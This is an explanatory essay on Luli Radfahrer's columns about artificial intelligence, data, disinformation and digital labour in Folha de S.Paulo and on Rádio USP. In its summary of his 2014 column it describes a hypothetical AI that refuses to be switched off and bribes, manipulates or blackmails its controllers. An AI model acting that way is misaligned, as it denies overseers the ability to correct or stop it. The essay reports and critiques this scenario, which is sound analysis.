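# Luli Radfahrer's columns on artificial intelligence in Folha de S.Paulo and on Rádio USP

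## Who Luli Radfahrer is and where his columns appeared

Luli Radfahrer teaches at the School of Communications and Arts of the University of São Paulo (ECA-USP) and explains digital culture to a general Brazilian public. He has had two regular columns, one in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, which ran until 19 April 2016, and a spoken one on Rádio USP, the university's radio station. The university's news site, Jornal da USP, publishes the spoken column with a short written summary. Artificial intelligence comes up in both columns, but they often discuss quite different kinds of it because the Folha column ended more than six years before ChatGPT was released.

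Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large collections of examples. A large language model is a generative system trained to predict text. Teaching slides from USP (2024) illustrate this with the sentence "The striker made a ____ in yesterday's match." The model assigns each candidate word a probability, such as 0.22 for *gol* (goal), 0.19 for *golaço* (a spectacular goal), 0.08 for *pedido* (request) and 0.03 for *bolo* (cake). It then adds a likely word to the text and repeats the process to build a sentence and eventually a page.

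To get these numbers, the software turns words into positions in a space of many dimensions, where their relative positions capture some of their meaning. Two early methods, Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), gave each word a single fixed position. The slides illustrate the problem with this using the Portuguese word *pilha*, which can mean a pile of books, a radio battery or, in slang, a friend's urging to get everyone out of the house. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, avoid this problem by adjusting each word's representation to the words near it.

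The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting anyone use a large language model through a chat window. The science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) explained that its algorithms are deep neural networks. The magazine expected the technology to reshape search engines and voice assistants, but thought it too early to know how far it would change people's lives. Another article in Pesquisa FAPESP reports that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could write a poem about the football club Palmeiras winning the 1951 Rio Cup in the versification of the *Odyssey*. OpenAI applied the same logic to DALL-E, which learned from digital photographs and generates new pictures. ChatGPT's fluent answers could still be wrong. The textbook chapter *ChatGPT, MariTalk e outros agentes de conversação* reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT, asked whether anything corrected its output, replied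 that it had no built-in filter for correctness.

### The Folha column

In his farewell Folha column, *Olá, preciso ir* ("Hello, I must be going"), Radfahrer (2016) counted more than 300 columns in six and a half years. This suggests that he started around October 2009 and wrote about 46 columns a year, close to one a week. A weekly schedule also fits his remark that he had thought of cutting back to one column a fortnight.

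Sérgio Dávila of Folha invited Radfahrer to write the column, and Radfahrer admitted he was somewhat nervous about it. People told him it would be a great shop window, but he thought of it as a great pane of glass, presumably meaning that it would expose him to attack. Because he had no background in journalism, he decided to do more research and make each column a small, almost academic study in the form of an opinion piece. He added that ready-made opinions were for Facebook. He took a while to find the format, and he thanked his first editor, Leonardo Cruz, for being patient.

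Radfahrer wrote in a farewell that each column took more than ten sources and about 150 pages of reference material, or some 45,000 pages over 300 columns. His figures are probably rounded, but they show that he wanted the column to popularise research. Brazilian universities describe their work as a tripod of teaching, research and *extensão*, meaning service to the public outside the university. Radfahrer said he had chosen to sacrifice research for a time for the sake of *extensão*. He considered a newspaper text more ephemeral than an academic publication, but thought nothing academic could match its reach.

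His general theme was innovation and the influence of digital technology on social life. His farewell column lists the subjects he had tried to simplify and links to an example of each. They include exploitation at work, hate speech, education, aesthetics, war, health, reading habits and politics. The list also includes artificial intelligence, with a link to a June 2014 column, *Suicídio por inteligência artificial* ("Suicide by artificial intelligence"), and technopoly, with a link to an April 2015 column. Technopoly is the critic Neil Postman's word for a culture that lets technology decide what counts as true and worthwhile. AI was one of more than a dozen themes, and he wrote about it as part of a broader argument about what digital technology does to people.

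He gave up the column because he wanted to get back to research. During 2015 he had completed his *livre-docência*, a Brazilian academic qualification above the doctorate, and had tried out some of the thesis's ideas on readers of the column, though he did not specify in which pieces. Once he had defended the thesis, new research needed more time than the column left him, even if he wrote it only fortnightly. He had watched respected intellectuals give in to the temptations of the market, and he considered it too selfish to abandon research in a country that needed it so badly.

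Radfahrer and Folha parted on friendly terms. He called it a "separation of convenience", like that of a couple who are fond of each other but have to live in different realities. He said they might get back together one day, and that the will was there. He planned to take a sabbatical from social media and revive his personal blog, where he would publish new work and republish some of the columns. By November 2016, Folha's page headed the piece "ex-columnist".

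A limited search found no columns or guest articles by Radfahrer in Folha from 2022 onward, and no interviews with him, though it could have missed an interview. His column ended six years and seven months before ChatGPT's release, a gap about as long as the column's entire run.

Because of that gap, a 2014 column with "artificial intelligence" in its title cannot be a judgement on large language models, even if a line from it seems to fit them. At most, it can show which worries he already had before the technology arrived.

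The university's repository has several of those older columns, but it catalogues him as Luiz Guilherme de Carvalho Antunes, so a search for "Radfahrer" may not find them all. *Eu vs. robô* ("Me vs. robot"; Radfahrer, 2012) appeared on page F6 of Folha's technology section, and the librarians indexed it under the internet, software and communication technology. They indexed *Escravos mecânicos* ("Mechanical slaves"; Radfahrer, 2014) under operating systems, androids and technology. *Datacracia* (Radfahrer, 2015) is about social networks and privacy, and its record also lists other titles of his, including one that translates as "Treating the mind as a machine is more dogma than science". The ECA library keeps the copies in its collection of academic production.

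### The Rádio USP column

Much less is recorded about the radio column, and its start date is uncertain. The earliest trace is an entry in Jornal da USP's *Arquivos anuais* (2021), the site's yearly archive, with a headline about technological innovations tending to become less perceptible. The entry is undated, but it appears among items about Rádio USP programmes broadcast on 27 and 28 March, so it probably dates from the last days of March 2021 or the first days of April. The column may well have started earlier.

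Three more entries appear on Jornal da USP's *tecnologia* page, near an item about a prize at the Web Summit Rio 2023, which suggests they date from around May 2023. In the first, Radfahrer explains extended reality, which combines augmented and virtual reality to make up for the limits of each. In the second, he argues that the big technology companies, then in crisis, must evolve and drop their current model. In the third, he says that communication professionals should lead the making of apps, with the developer as only one part of the process.

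Each of the four entries consists of a headline and one sentence reporting what Radfahrer "explains", "comments" or "says". None gives the length of a broadcast or how often the column aired. The entries are also less direct evidence of his opinions than the Folha columns, which he wrote himself, subject to editing. Someone at Jornal da USP summarized each spoken commentary in a sentence, and the headline may be blunter than anything he said on air. For example, the headline "Apps should be developed by communication professionals" is stronger than the sentence below it, which keeps a role for the developer.

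None of the four is about ChatGPT, language models or image generators, so his views on generative AI have to come from other editions of the column. The same 2023 page does, however, carry pieces by other USP academics on regulating AI and on the economics behind it, a specialist's view that AI does not replace a professional's knowledge, and a notice for an online event about education and ChatGPT.

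It is unclear whether the column is still running in late 2026. Two stretches of Jornal da USP's *Arquivos anuais* (2026), one from late April and the other from early June, contain about thirty items, and none mentions Radfahrer. The June stretch announces a new Rádio USP podcast on AI in everyday life, *Conversar.I.A.*, presented by Giselle Beiguelman and Rosana Hermann. The lack of any mention of Radfahrer is weak evidence that his column has stopped, because thirty items are a small fraction of what the site publishes in a year, a periodic column could easily fall outside both periods, and some entries name no speaker. One of those entries, from April, covers Anthropic's Mythos model and the concentration of technological power, which is close to his usual subjects, but nothing in the entry connects it to him.

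The table lists the radio entries and the dated pieces closest to AI, with the form in which each is available. Dates marked "about" are inferences from neighbouring items.

| Date | Piece | Outlet | Available as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2012 | *Eu vs. robô* | Folha | Copy in the ECA library |
| 3 March 2014 | *Escravos mecânicos* | Folha | Copy in the ECA library |
| June 2014 | *Suicídio por inteligência artificial* | Folha | Page on Folha's site |
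| 7 April 2015 | *Datacracia* | Folha | Copy in the ECA library |
| April 2015 | *Ferramentas, tecnocracia e tecnopólio* | Folha | Page on Folha's site |
| 19 April 2016 | *Olá, preciso ir* | Folha | Full text |
| About March or April 2021 | On less perceptible innovation | Rádio USP | Headline and one-sentence summary |
| About May 2023 | On extended reality | Rádio USP | Headline and one-sentence summary |
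| About May 2023 | On the big technology companies' model | Rádio USP | Headline and one-sentence summary |
| About May 2023 | On who should develop apps | Rádio USP | Headline and one-sentence summary |

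## AI's abilities, technological promises and creative work

Radfahrer (2014) gave his fullest account of what machines can do in *Suicídio por Inteligência Artificial*, published in Folha on 23 June 2014. He asked readers to imagine that humanity had judged itself a failed species, lacked the courage to kill itself and built the perfect psychopath to do it. He admitted that this sounded like a bad science-fiction script, but thought it could be quite close.

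### What machines can do

Behind the joke is a fairly orderly argument:

1. AI already does hundreds of everyday tasks very well, in areas such as finance, hospitals, transport and cars. Removing it would cause a crisis, and machines will soon make most of the decisions that govern people's lives.
2. The human mind carries out physical processes. Recreating it will be extremely complex but not impossible. Engineers need not take the brain apart to do so, just as they did not have to imitate a bird to build a flying machine.
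3. A machine that reaches human self-knowledge may not stop there. Biology does not limit its evolution, so it could go on improving indefinitely and produce new offspring every minute.
4. Such a machine would not let anyone switch it off, because that would harm its goals. It would pursue the goals people had programmed into it even if it used up human resources or fried the biosphere with its heat.
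5. It would have no remorse or empathy, so it would not hesitate to bribe, manipulate or blackmail its controllers.
6. Programming loyalty into it is very difficult, and no developer seems worried about this. Military investment in the field points the other way.
7. People must therefore impose an ethics on machines while they still can.

Most of Radfahrer's case for human-level AI rests on the claim that the mind is physical. If it is, an artificial equivalent is possible in principle, but that doesn't tell us when one might arrive. For the timing, he relied on unnamed specialists who put the chance of AI comparable to a human at more than 10% within 15 years (by 2029) and more than 50% by the middle of the century, which he called "practically tomorrow". The forecast would be hard to fault even if no such AI existed by 2029, since a 10% chance would make that the likely outcome.

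Radfahrer's argument about switching the machine off is stronger than he made it sound. He attributed the machine's refusal to self-awareness, but the reason he gave concerns goals. A program that had a goal and could foresee being switched off would have that reason whether or not it was aware of anything. His portrayal of the machine as a psychopath is weaker, because he called it selfish, paranoid and cold but wrote in the same column that nobody could know what such a mind would think. His plainer statement that machines are amoral is easier to defend, because a system can do harm through indifference without having any of a psychopath's traits. He presumably meant that machines are amoral unless someone makes them otherwise, since he asked people to impose an ethics on them, but he did not say who should do this or how.

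The column's technical details have dated more than its worries. Radfahrer listed a dozen or so obscure "companies" in the race, along with Google, Facebook and Amazon, but several of them are research designs. SOAR and LIDA, for example, are architectures for a general artificial mind, and AIXItl is a mathematical model. He expected progress to come from genetic algorithms, which recombine candidate solutions in search of the best result. He mentioned neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, only in a list that also included nanotechnology and quantum computing. However, his complaint that the process was becoming as obscure as it was advanced also applies to neural networks, since no programmer writes their internal rules by hand.

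Three years earlier, Radfahrer (2011) had taken a very different view in the Folha column *A forma e a função* ("Form and function"). He wrote that the great error of the last century's information scientists was to believe technology could synthesise intelligence. He thought technology instead imitates life, in which small, fragile organisms support and parasitise one another and solve their problems as a group. On a plain reading, he had changed his mind by 2014, though he does not mention this in that year's column. The two columns can still be reconciled if the earlier one is about networks of people and devices and the later one is about a single designed mind.

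The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has taken something like the 2011 position further. In an interview with Folha de S.Paulo (2023), which the USP computer scientist Valdemar Setzer later annotated, Nicolelis said that AI was marketing rather than intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the result of millions of years of evolution, which binary code cannot compute, and that it was absurd to call models like ChatGPT ten times more intelligent than a human being. Nicolelis has worked with neural networks for 30 years. At the opening of the 2014 World Cup in São Paulo, eleven days before Radfahrer's column on AI came out, a wheelchair user kicked a ball using a device Nicolelis had developed.

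Evolution explains where human intelligence came from, but to conclude that machines cannot be intelligent, Nicolelis must also assume that nothing can be intelligent without having evolved. Radfahrer's comparison with birds challenges that assumption, because flight also took millions of years to evolve, yet aeroplanes can fly. But an aeroplane cannot do everything a bird does, such as perch on a branch, and if "intelligence" means everything a human brain does, a machine could solve very hard problems and still not be intelligent. Nicolelis could also be right about the "ten times" claim whatever machines can do, because the claim assumes that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

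The claim that AI is only marketing is hard to defend by late 2026, because AI has proved major open theorems. If synthesising intelligence means building a system that can do this kind of intellectual work, Radfahrer was wrong in 2011 and closer to the truth in 2014. Proving theorems can't settle whether he was right if the phrase means recreating a living mind.

AI's abilities are also uneven, which Radfahrer did not anticipate in his 2014 column. He imagined AI growing out of its infancy, reaching the human level and then becoming thousands of times more intelligent than its controllers. Instead, AI has proved open conjectures while still failing some questions that most people would get right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) found that the best models averaged only 86% on questions people find easy when they had to be right consistently. There may therefore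 be no particular day on which AI becomes "comparable to human".

It is unclear how far Radfahrer would now revise his account. No publicly available text or recording of a Rádio USP column by him on ChatGPT, language models or image generators has been found.

### Technological promises

In his 2014 column, Radfahrer was already sceptical about technological promises, even though he set almost no limit on what machines might do. He criticised the idea of the "singularity", the moment when, according to enthusiasts, humans and machines will merge into a single superintelligence. He thought this was a mystical vision with a thin rational coating, seductive because it offers unimaginable wealth and power, youth and eternal life. Even if machines could deliver all this, he argued, nobody could guarantee they would want to.

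Radfahrer made a broader version of the criticism in Folha on 28 April 2015. *Ferramentas, tecnocracia e tecnopólio* (Radfahrer, 2015) summarises Neil Postman's book *Technopoly*, which sorts societies by their relationship with technology. In a tool-using culture, tools have a few clear functions. A knife or a plough solves a physical problem, a paintbrush serves art, and a thurible, which holds burning incense at a Catholic mass, serves a ritual. People value these things without worshipping them. Radfahrer pointed out that Christians use the cross, an old instrument of torture, as a symbol of love and forgiveness, and said he knew of no sect that worships it for its efficiency as a punishment.

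Technocracy arrived with the Industrial Revolution, when tools began to compete with the surrounding culture's values. Efficiency became the main value, and people came to believe that whatever could be done should be done. Poverty, until then seen as a misfortune and a shared responsibility, came to be seen as incompetence. Technopoly is the dictatorship of technocracy. Under it, nobody has to ban the old customs, because they become invisible and therefore irrelevant.

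The main product of a technopoly is information, which is supposed to solve the world's problems. Radfahrer objected that a lack of information hardly explains hunger or war. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks more data will end either of them, but information can still help. An early warning of a failed harvest, for example, can save lives if a government acts on it. Radfahrer traced the trouble to the telegraph rather than the internet, saying the telegraph gave people the idea of information without context or purpose, sent quickly and in bulk to nobody in particular.

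The column never mentions AI by name, but his description of judgement in a technopoly is the part most relevant to it. In such a society, people rank a machine's verdict above a human one because it is precise, while human judgement is ambiguous and complex. They treat uncertainty as a defect and whatever nobody can measure as nonexistent or worthless. He saw the greatest danger in handing social, moral or political matters to a bureaucrat, human or technological, who is indifferent to everything outside a narrow speciality, with usually disastrous results when a case calls for flexible rules.

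This fits a language model less well than it fits software that gives people scores. A language model works with probabilities, can give different answers to the same question, and writes with much of the ambiguity of ordinary speech. People who defer to one are probably responding to its fluency or convenience rather than to its exactness. The warning about indifference does not depend on exactness, so it can still apply to language models.

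Much of the column explains Postman's ideas, and it is not always clear which points are Radfahrer's own. The ending is his, though. In it, he wished he could hear what Postman, who died in 2003, would say about a world shaped by the "mechanical slaves" that were supposed to serve people.

In a Rádio USP column of uncertain date, Radfahrer extends the same doubt to techno-optimism, the belief that technology can solve every problem, including the largest global ones. He argues that inequality has not fallen as technology has spread. Persistent inequality would be a counterexample to the claim that spreading technology is enough to solve every major problem. It would not refute the weaker claim that technology *can* solve every problem, since the right invention may not exist yet. But that claim is not worth much as a prediction, because an optimist can give the same defense for any problem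 that remains unsolved.

His observation refutes the strongest form of techno-optimism. It does little to weaken the more modest view that technology usually improves people's lives when institutions distribute the benefits reasonably well, although that view still needs better evidence. Poor people can live longer and earn more while the gap between them and the rich stays the same. Inequality might also have been worse without the technology, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule that out. The kind of inequality he means matters too, because the gap between countries can narrow while the gaps within them widen.

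In a harsher Folha column from May 2015, *O triste fim do sonho hippie* ("The sad end of the hippie dream"), Radfahrer (2015) attacked a "bizarre salad" of hippie anarchism, economic liberalism and technological determinism, the idea that technology sets the course of society by itself. He wrote that this determinism tends only to increase unhappiness and segregation. One of his examples was the digital artisan, who gains "autonomy" over the pace and place of work and in exchange gets longer hours and shorter deadlines than earlier generations, without holidays or job security. The example shows how a promise can come true in a narrow sense and still leave workers worse off, but it does not establish that belief in determinism caused this.

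Radfahrer is critical of technology but not opposed to it. In an undated Folha column, he called for "digital ambivalence", refusing to accept efficiency as the main goal of relationships or to treat technology as part of the natural order. He expected this critical attitude to put technology back in its place and make it better. The note at the foot of the column describes him as a consultant in digital innovation with clients in Brazil, the United States, Europe and the Middle East.

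Ten years after Radfahrer left Folha, Tatiana Roque, a historian of mathematics, similarly separated hype from ability. In *'Hype da IA' não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano* ("'AI hype' must not demean human thought"), Roque (2026) went back to Alan Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people would stop questioning whether machines were intelligent and forget the debate about what human thought means. She sees over-excitement about technology returning and warns that failing to admit the limits of what we know could lead to great catastrophes while AI is developing so quickly. She takes the speed of development for granted. Radfahrer shared her worry about demeaning people. He ended another undated Folha column by remarking that, for the first time outside science fiction, "human" had become a pejorative.

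Roque and Radfahrer differ over how much choice is left. Roque holds that history shows the course of technology is not inevitable, whereas Radfahrer in 2014 described the transfer of control to machines as a road with no way back, even as he urged people to act before it was too late. New evidence of what AI can do challenges both positions less than it challenges Nicolelis's. A new proof by a machine is evidence against the claim that it has no intelligence, but it doesn't show whether the machine will make society fairer or people happier.

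### Creative work and authorship

Radfahrer's main statement on aesthetics, *O mundo digital é 'kitsch'*, appeared in Folha on 19 January 2016, almost seven years before ChatGPT. It discusses advertising, consumers and social media and does not mention AI. Kitsch is a German-derived term for mass-produced objects that imitate art. Radfahrer wrote that avant-garde artists try to replicate the processes of art, while kitsch copies only its effects. The American critic Clement Greenberg had drawn the same distinction in *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* in 1939. In Radfahrer's account, the meaning of kitsch has to be immediate and require no intellectual effort, whereas genuine art encourages people to decipher it and become better in the process.

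Radfahrer blamed an attention economy with many stars and a small audience. In his view, a growing number of self-described artists wanted a creative activity alongside their jobs and cared more about possible fame than about skill. He argued that once every opinion is legitimate, no criterion is definitive, and people fall back on what they already know. He found counterfeits all over social media, including fake art on Instagram, fake irony on Twitter and fake life on Facebook, and put Romero Britto's paintings and Mickey Mouse watches in the same category. Much of this is a matter of taste, and he relies partly on contempt for "mediocre" consumers where he should give an argument.

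Radfahrer's complaint in the column was about what people ask of art and what they use it for, and by that standard a painting made by hand can be kitsch. His line about copying effects does not support a verdict on image generators, even though they learn from existing pictures. He had no occasion to consider whether a demanding work made with a generator could avoid being kitsch.

In a Folha column from March 2015, *Democracia, controle e escravidão* ("Democracy, control and slavery"), Radfahrer (2015) came closer to the subject of authorship, though he did not discuss who the author is when software produces the work. He took up the philosopher Walter Benjamin's idea of the "aura" of a work of art, which consists of its originality, authenticity and uniqueness. He claimed that the aura now resides in the devices that reproduce the work, so that the frame has replaced the picture. This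 makes sense as a remark about where people direct their admiration, although a mass-produced telephone is not unique. He also wrote that art and culture encourage people to go beyond their own experience, whereas the endless consumption of personalised experiences is a form of slavery.

In a Rádio USP column, Radfahrer argues that communication professionals should lead the making of apps, which would give them creative authority in practice. The argument partly resembles his account of tool-using cultures, in which the culture directed what people invented and how they used it. It also favours the profession he trains at ECA-USP. An app can fail because nobody thought about its users or because the people in charge did not understand what the software could safely do, so the case for putting communicators first is stronger for a news app than for one that controls a medical device.

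The published summary of that column does not mention AI-written code. In another item on the same Jornal da USP page, a professor at USP's computer science institute in São Carlos makes a related point about ChatGPT. He or she says people with professional knowledge can give such tools better requests, then analyse and improve the results.

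## Disinformation, personal data and inequality

On Rádio USP, Radfahrer argues that AI spreads disinformation and strengthens polarising and sensationalist speech, and that people must fight disinformation at its root. This is a more everyday worry than the scheming machine of his 2014 column, because people can mislead one another with ordinary software.

### Disinformation and its root

AI can contribute to disinformation in two ways. Generative systems can easily make false text, pictures and voices, and recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a person's feed, can favour whatever provokes a reaction. Radfahrer's point about polarising speech fits recommendation algorithms better, since a language model can write a dull, balanced text as easily as an angry one. It is uncertain how much weight he gives to each, which matters because they need different remedies. For example,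 a tool that detects fake videos has no effect on a genuine video that a platform promotes because it makes people furious.

It is also unclear what he thinks the root is, though his Folha columns suggest he might blame the platforms, their users or both. In *O domínio do Facebookistão* ("The dominion of Facebookistan"), Radfahrer (2015) began with totalitarian regimes that pass for democracies and whose people come to believe the official story. He then described Facebook as a fief with its own laws, customs and vassals, supported by Instagram and WhatsApp. In *O mito da neutralidade tecnológica* ("The myth of technological neutrality"), published in Folha on 8 December 2014, he asked people to give up their blind devotion to technology and demand better behaviour from the rich companies that supply it. That puts some of the responsibility on users, as does his farewell column, in which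 he thanked readers for helping him spread a little digital awareness and good sense in a country that badly needed reflection.

There is a good case for tackling disinformation on the platforms first. *Inteligências Artificiais entram em campo na arena da desinformação* ("Artificial intelligences take the field in the arena of disinformation"), published in Jornal da USP in 2023, describes how X, formerly Twitter, and other platforms helped people pass off old videos as new during the war between Israel and Hamas. Financial incentives drove the practice, which doesn't require AI. In the same article, Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at USP, warns that the cycle of disinformation and polarisation can lead to real violence. If money is the main cause, paying people less for attention should reduce the supply of falsehoods, whether or not they were made with AI. But this would do little to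 stop a government that spreads lies for political reasons, even at a loss.

A limited search found no count of AI-made content from Brazil's October 2026 election, so the nearest evidence comes from before the vote. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026), published in April, reported on a study by the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa of 1,294 professional fact-checks in at least ten languages. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Threatens Democracies, Study Finds* (2026), 81.2% of the AI disinformation cases had emerged in the previous two years. That would be about 1,050 cases if the percentage covers the whole sample.

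Fact-checkers evidently encounter far more AI-made falsehoods than they used to, as one would expect from Radfahrer's argument. The figures are much weaker evidence of harm. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, and they probably look harder for AI now than they did before ChatGPT. A count of fact-checks also treats a video with ten million viewers the same as one with three hundred. Because the sample covers ten or more languages, the total cannot show how much of this material reached Brazilian voters, let alone whether it changed anyone's vote.

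Araújo, Mesquita and Silva studied two Brazilian cases from 2025 to see how generative AI can spread disinformation by simulating authenticity. The cases were a video of the virtual character Marisa Maiô and a campaign by the town government of Ulianópolis, in Pará, for its São João festival. Both circulated widely on social media. They show how convincing synthetic video had become, but they are poor proxies for election propaganda, because a viewer who mistakes an invented presenter for a real one is wrong about how the video was made but may not have picked up any false belief that matters.

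The campaigns OpenAI reported in October 2026 are a better test, because there is some information about how their material spread. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) reported that the company had banned accounts behind two operations. By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

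This supports Radfahrer's claim that AI helps spread disinformation, but not the idea that machine-written posts are overwhelming the public. Comments are the easiest content to mass-produce, and they seem to have achieved the least. The operators had more success when they combined ChatGPT with older methods, such as a respectable-looking institute, a supposed leak or an outlet willing to print a stranger's article. An official denial shows that a claim worried someone important, but not that the public believed it. We also can't learn much about polarisation from the two operations without evidence of how people's opinions changed. OpenAI also has a limited view of campaigns run on other companies' models.

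If these cases are typical, fighting disinformation at its source would require dull work such as checking a contributor's identity before publishing an article. Better detection of AI-written text would not be enough, because a person could write the same false article without AI.

### Datacracia

In *Datacracia* ("Datacracy"), published in Folha on 7 April 2015, Radfahrer wrote about how companies collect the traces people leave through calls, card payments, GPS and social networks. The resulting databases reveal the movements of a city with increasing precision. He thought private life as people had known it was over, and that complaining about this was as fruitless as complaining about television sets.

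He said that advertisers and the great "merchants of information", among them telephone companies, banks and supermarkets, already had this power and used it without their customers' consent or knowledge. He added that Facebook and Google are not free, because they sell users' data to whoever pays most. More accurately, they mostly sell advertisers the chance to reach particular users and keep the data themselves. This makes the companies more powerful than he suggested, because advertisers have to pay again each time they want to reach those users.

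In response, Radfahrer proposed putting the same methods to public use. He argued that modern institutions date from an age of carriages, steam and carrier pigeons. Parties and unions treat their members as a uniform mass, although people now group themselves by affinity more than by neighbourhood, job or income. Members of each urban "tribe" go to similar places, dress alike and spend similarly. With enough data, researchers can model these groups, detect anomalies, compare scenarios and adjust services to meet demand.

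He said that one could then, to some extent, observe human beings like ants or bees. Human thought is rich and unpredictable, he argued, but making thousands of decisions a day is hard work, and most people feel freer than they are. He cited unnamed social experiments in which people rarely departed from their usual patterns. He concluded that new algorithms could support a *datacracia*, a form of administration that uses behavioural data to prevent shortages, guide investment and simulate policies before trying them. He imagined cities whose water, food, waste, transport, education and energy systems would regulate themselves according to public needs and preferences.

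The column does not mention AI, but much of his proposal relies on predicting from patterns in data, as machine learning does. The proposal is most convincing for services such as water and buses. An engineer can forecast tomorrow's demand for water without knowing who will take a shower. It is much less convincing where an official has to decide about a person, because even a rule that is right about 99% of people would be wrong about 100,000 residents in a city of ten million.

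Radfahrer acknowledged that such a system might make government impersonal and technocratic and reduce the role of mayors until it disappeared. He thought well-intentioned administrations should treat the technology as a technical consultant, to cut waste and become more humane. But this depends on good intentions, and a mayor with bad ones would have the same databases. Three weeks later, in his technopoly column, he warned about indifferent bureaucrats. The proposal is consistent with that warning only if elected officials keep the final decision and have the time and knowledge to overrule the forecast.

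He made a similar case about Brazil in an undated Folha column. Radfahrer pointed out that any medium-sized company monitors social media for opportunities and crises. He argued that by doing the same, the Brazilian government could have avoided many of the embarrassments in preparing for the World Cup, and could have spotted the disasters at Petrobras and Eletrobrás, the state-controlled oil and electricity companies, before the rating agencies downgraded them. The World Cup example is plausible, because people complain publicly about late building work and bad transport. Petrobras is a harder case, because much of its trouble involved bribes that those involved had every reason to hide, and the public could not post about bribes it did not know about.

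A government that watches social media to hear complaints can also use it to identify the people complaining. At the end of *Datacracia*, Radfahrer insisted that nobody should use the collected data for shady purposes, and wrote that the temptation to abuse such power was even greater than the power itself. He wanted a strong legal and institutional system to decide what form the *datacracia* took, protecting individual liberties and encouraging transparency. This is hard to reconcile with the column's opening, which treated complaining about surveillance as fruitless, because complaints are one way to get laws that limit what companies and governments do with data.

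That demand for legal safeguards is Radfahrer's closest known approach to a view on regulation, and it concerns data rather than AI. Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would set requirements for AI systems according to their risk. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but its exact status in December 2026 is uncertain. No statement by Radfahrer on the bill has been found.

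### Labour, war and dependence

Radfahrer (2016), in *Os escravos contemporâneos criados pela tecnologia* ("The contemporary slaves created by technology"), turned from surveillance to the people whose work is hidden behind machines. The column, in which AI is central, appeared in Folha on 12 April 2016, a week before his farewell. He began with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that Baron Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769 and that beat Napoleon, among others. A skilled player hidden inside moved the pieces with levers. In 2005 Amazon gave the same name to a service it described as "artificial artificial intelligence", in which people do small jobs that pass for the work of software.

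The service breaks a large job into tasks that take five minutes at most. Anyone with an email address can do them, and more than 100,000 people did. They transcribed audio, identified objects in photographs, moderated comments, removed duplicates and tidied the databases behind online shops. They also liked and shared content for clients, so anyone could buy the appearance of popularity well before language models could write comments. Some Asian "virtual girlfriend" apps replaced their conversation software with people.

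Each task usually paid between one cent and five dollars, and few workers made more than US$2 an hour. Radfahrer noted that this was above the minimum wage, presumably Brazil's, but that internet access, equipment and electricity used up the difference. Workers had no benefits or job security, and a dishonest client could, with little explanation, reject finished work and refuse to pay. He compared the system to the assembly lines of the early Industrial Revolution and thought the lack of oversight made child labour and excessive hours very hard to prevent.

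"Slaves" is too strong a word for people who can close the browser and leave. He explains better why they do not protest. They fear losing a small income, and they cannot tell how many others are in the same position, whereas workers on an assembly line could see one another. The clients are just as hard to identify, because a multinational's job is anonymous and split into small pieces by the time it reaches a worker.

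Radfahrer expected computers to overtake people at these tasks in about three decades, around 2046. His forecast was too slow, as AI now routinely does many of them, including transcription and answering questions by message. Yet the hidden workers have not disappeared, since companies also pay people to label the examples from which models learn and to rate the models' answers. He described such workers as filling in until the machines improved, and did not anticipate how much of their work would go into improving the machines.

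On war, the farewell column links to *Pior do que Hiroshima* ("Worse than Hiroshima"), published in Folha in November 2015. It is unclear whether that column discusses AI, and the title gives no reason to assume it does. Radfahrer's only known remark on AI and the military is the brief one about investment in his 2014 column.

On Rádio USP, Radfahrer has also discussed cybersecurity and technological dependence. The two subjects are related because an attack does more damage when people depend on the technology it disables. A hospital whose staff can still work on paper can get through a day without its computers, while one whose staff have forgotten how may have to turn patients away. Better security makes such outages less likely, but limiting their damage requires a working alternative.

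In another Rádio USP column, he argues that technology widens social differences unless it addresses them. This is a stronger claim than his observation that inequality has not fallen as technology has spread. His column on hidden labour gives a small example. Amazon paid workers with American bank accounts in money and the rest in gift vouchers, so workers in poorer countries would usually get a less useful reward for the same work.

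The word "unless" makes the general claim difficult to test, because whenever a technology narrows a gap, one can say afterwards that it must have addressed the problem. Cheap mobile phones are hard to fit to the claim, since they reached many poor people largely because manufacturers wanted more customers. The claim is more useful as advice to designers and governments, who can check before launching a service which people will be unable to pay for it, connect to it or receive money through it.
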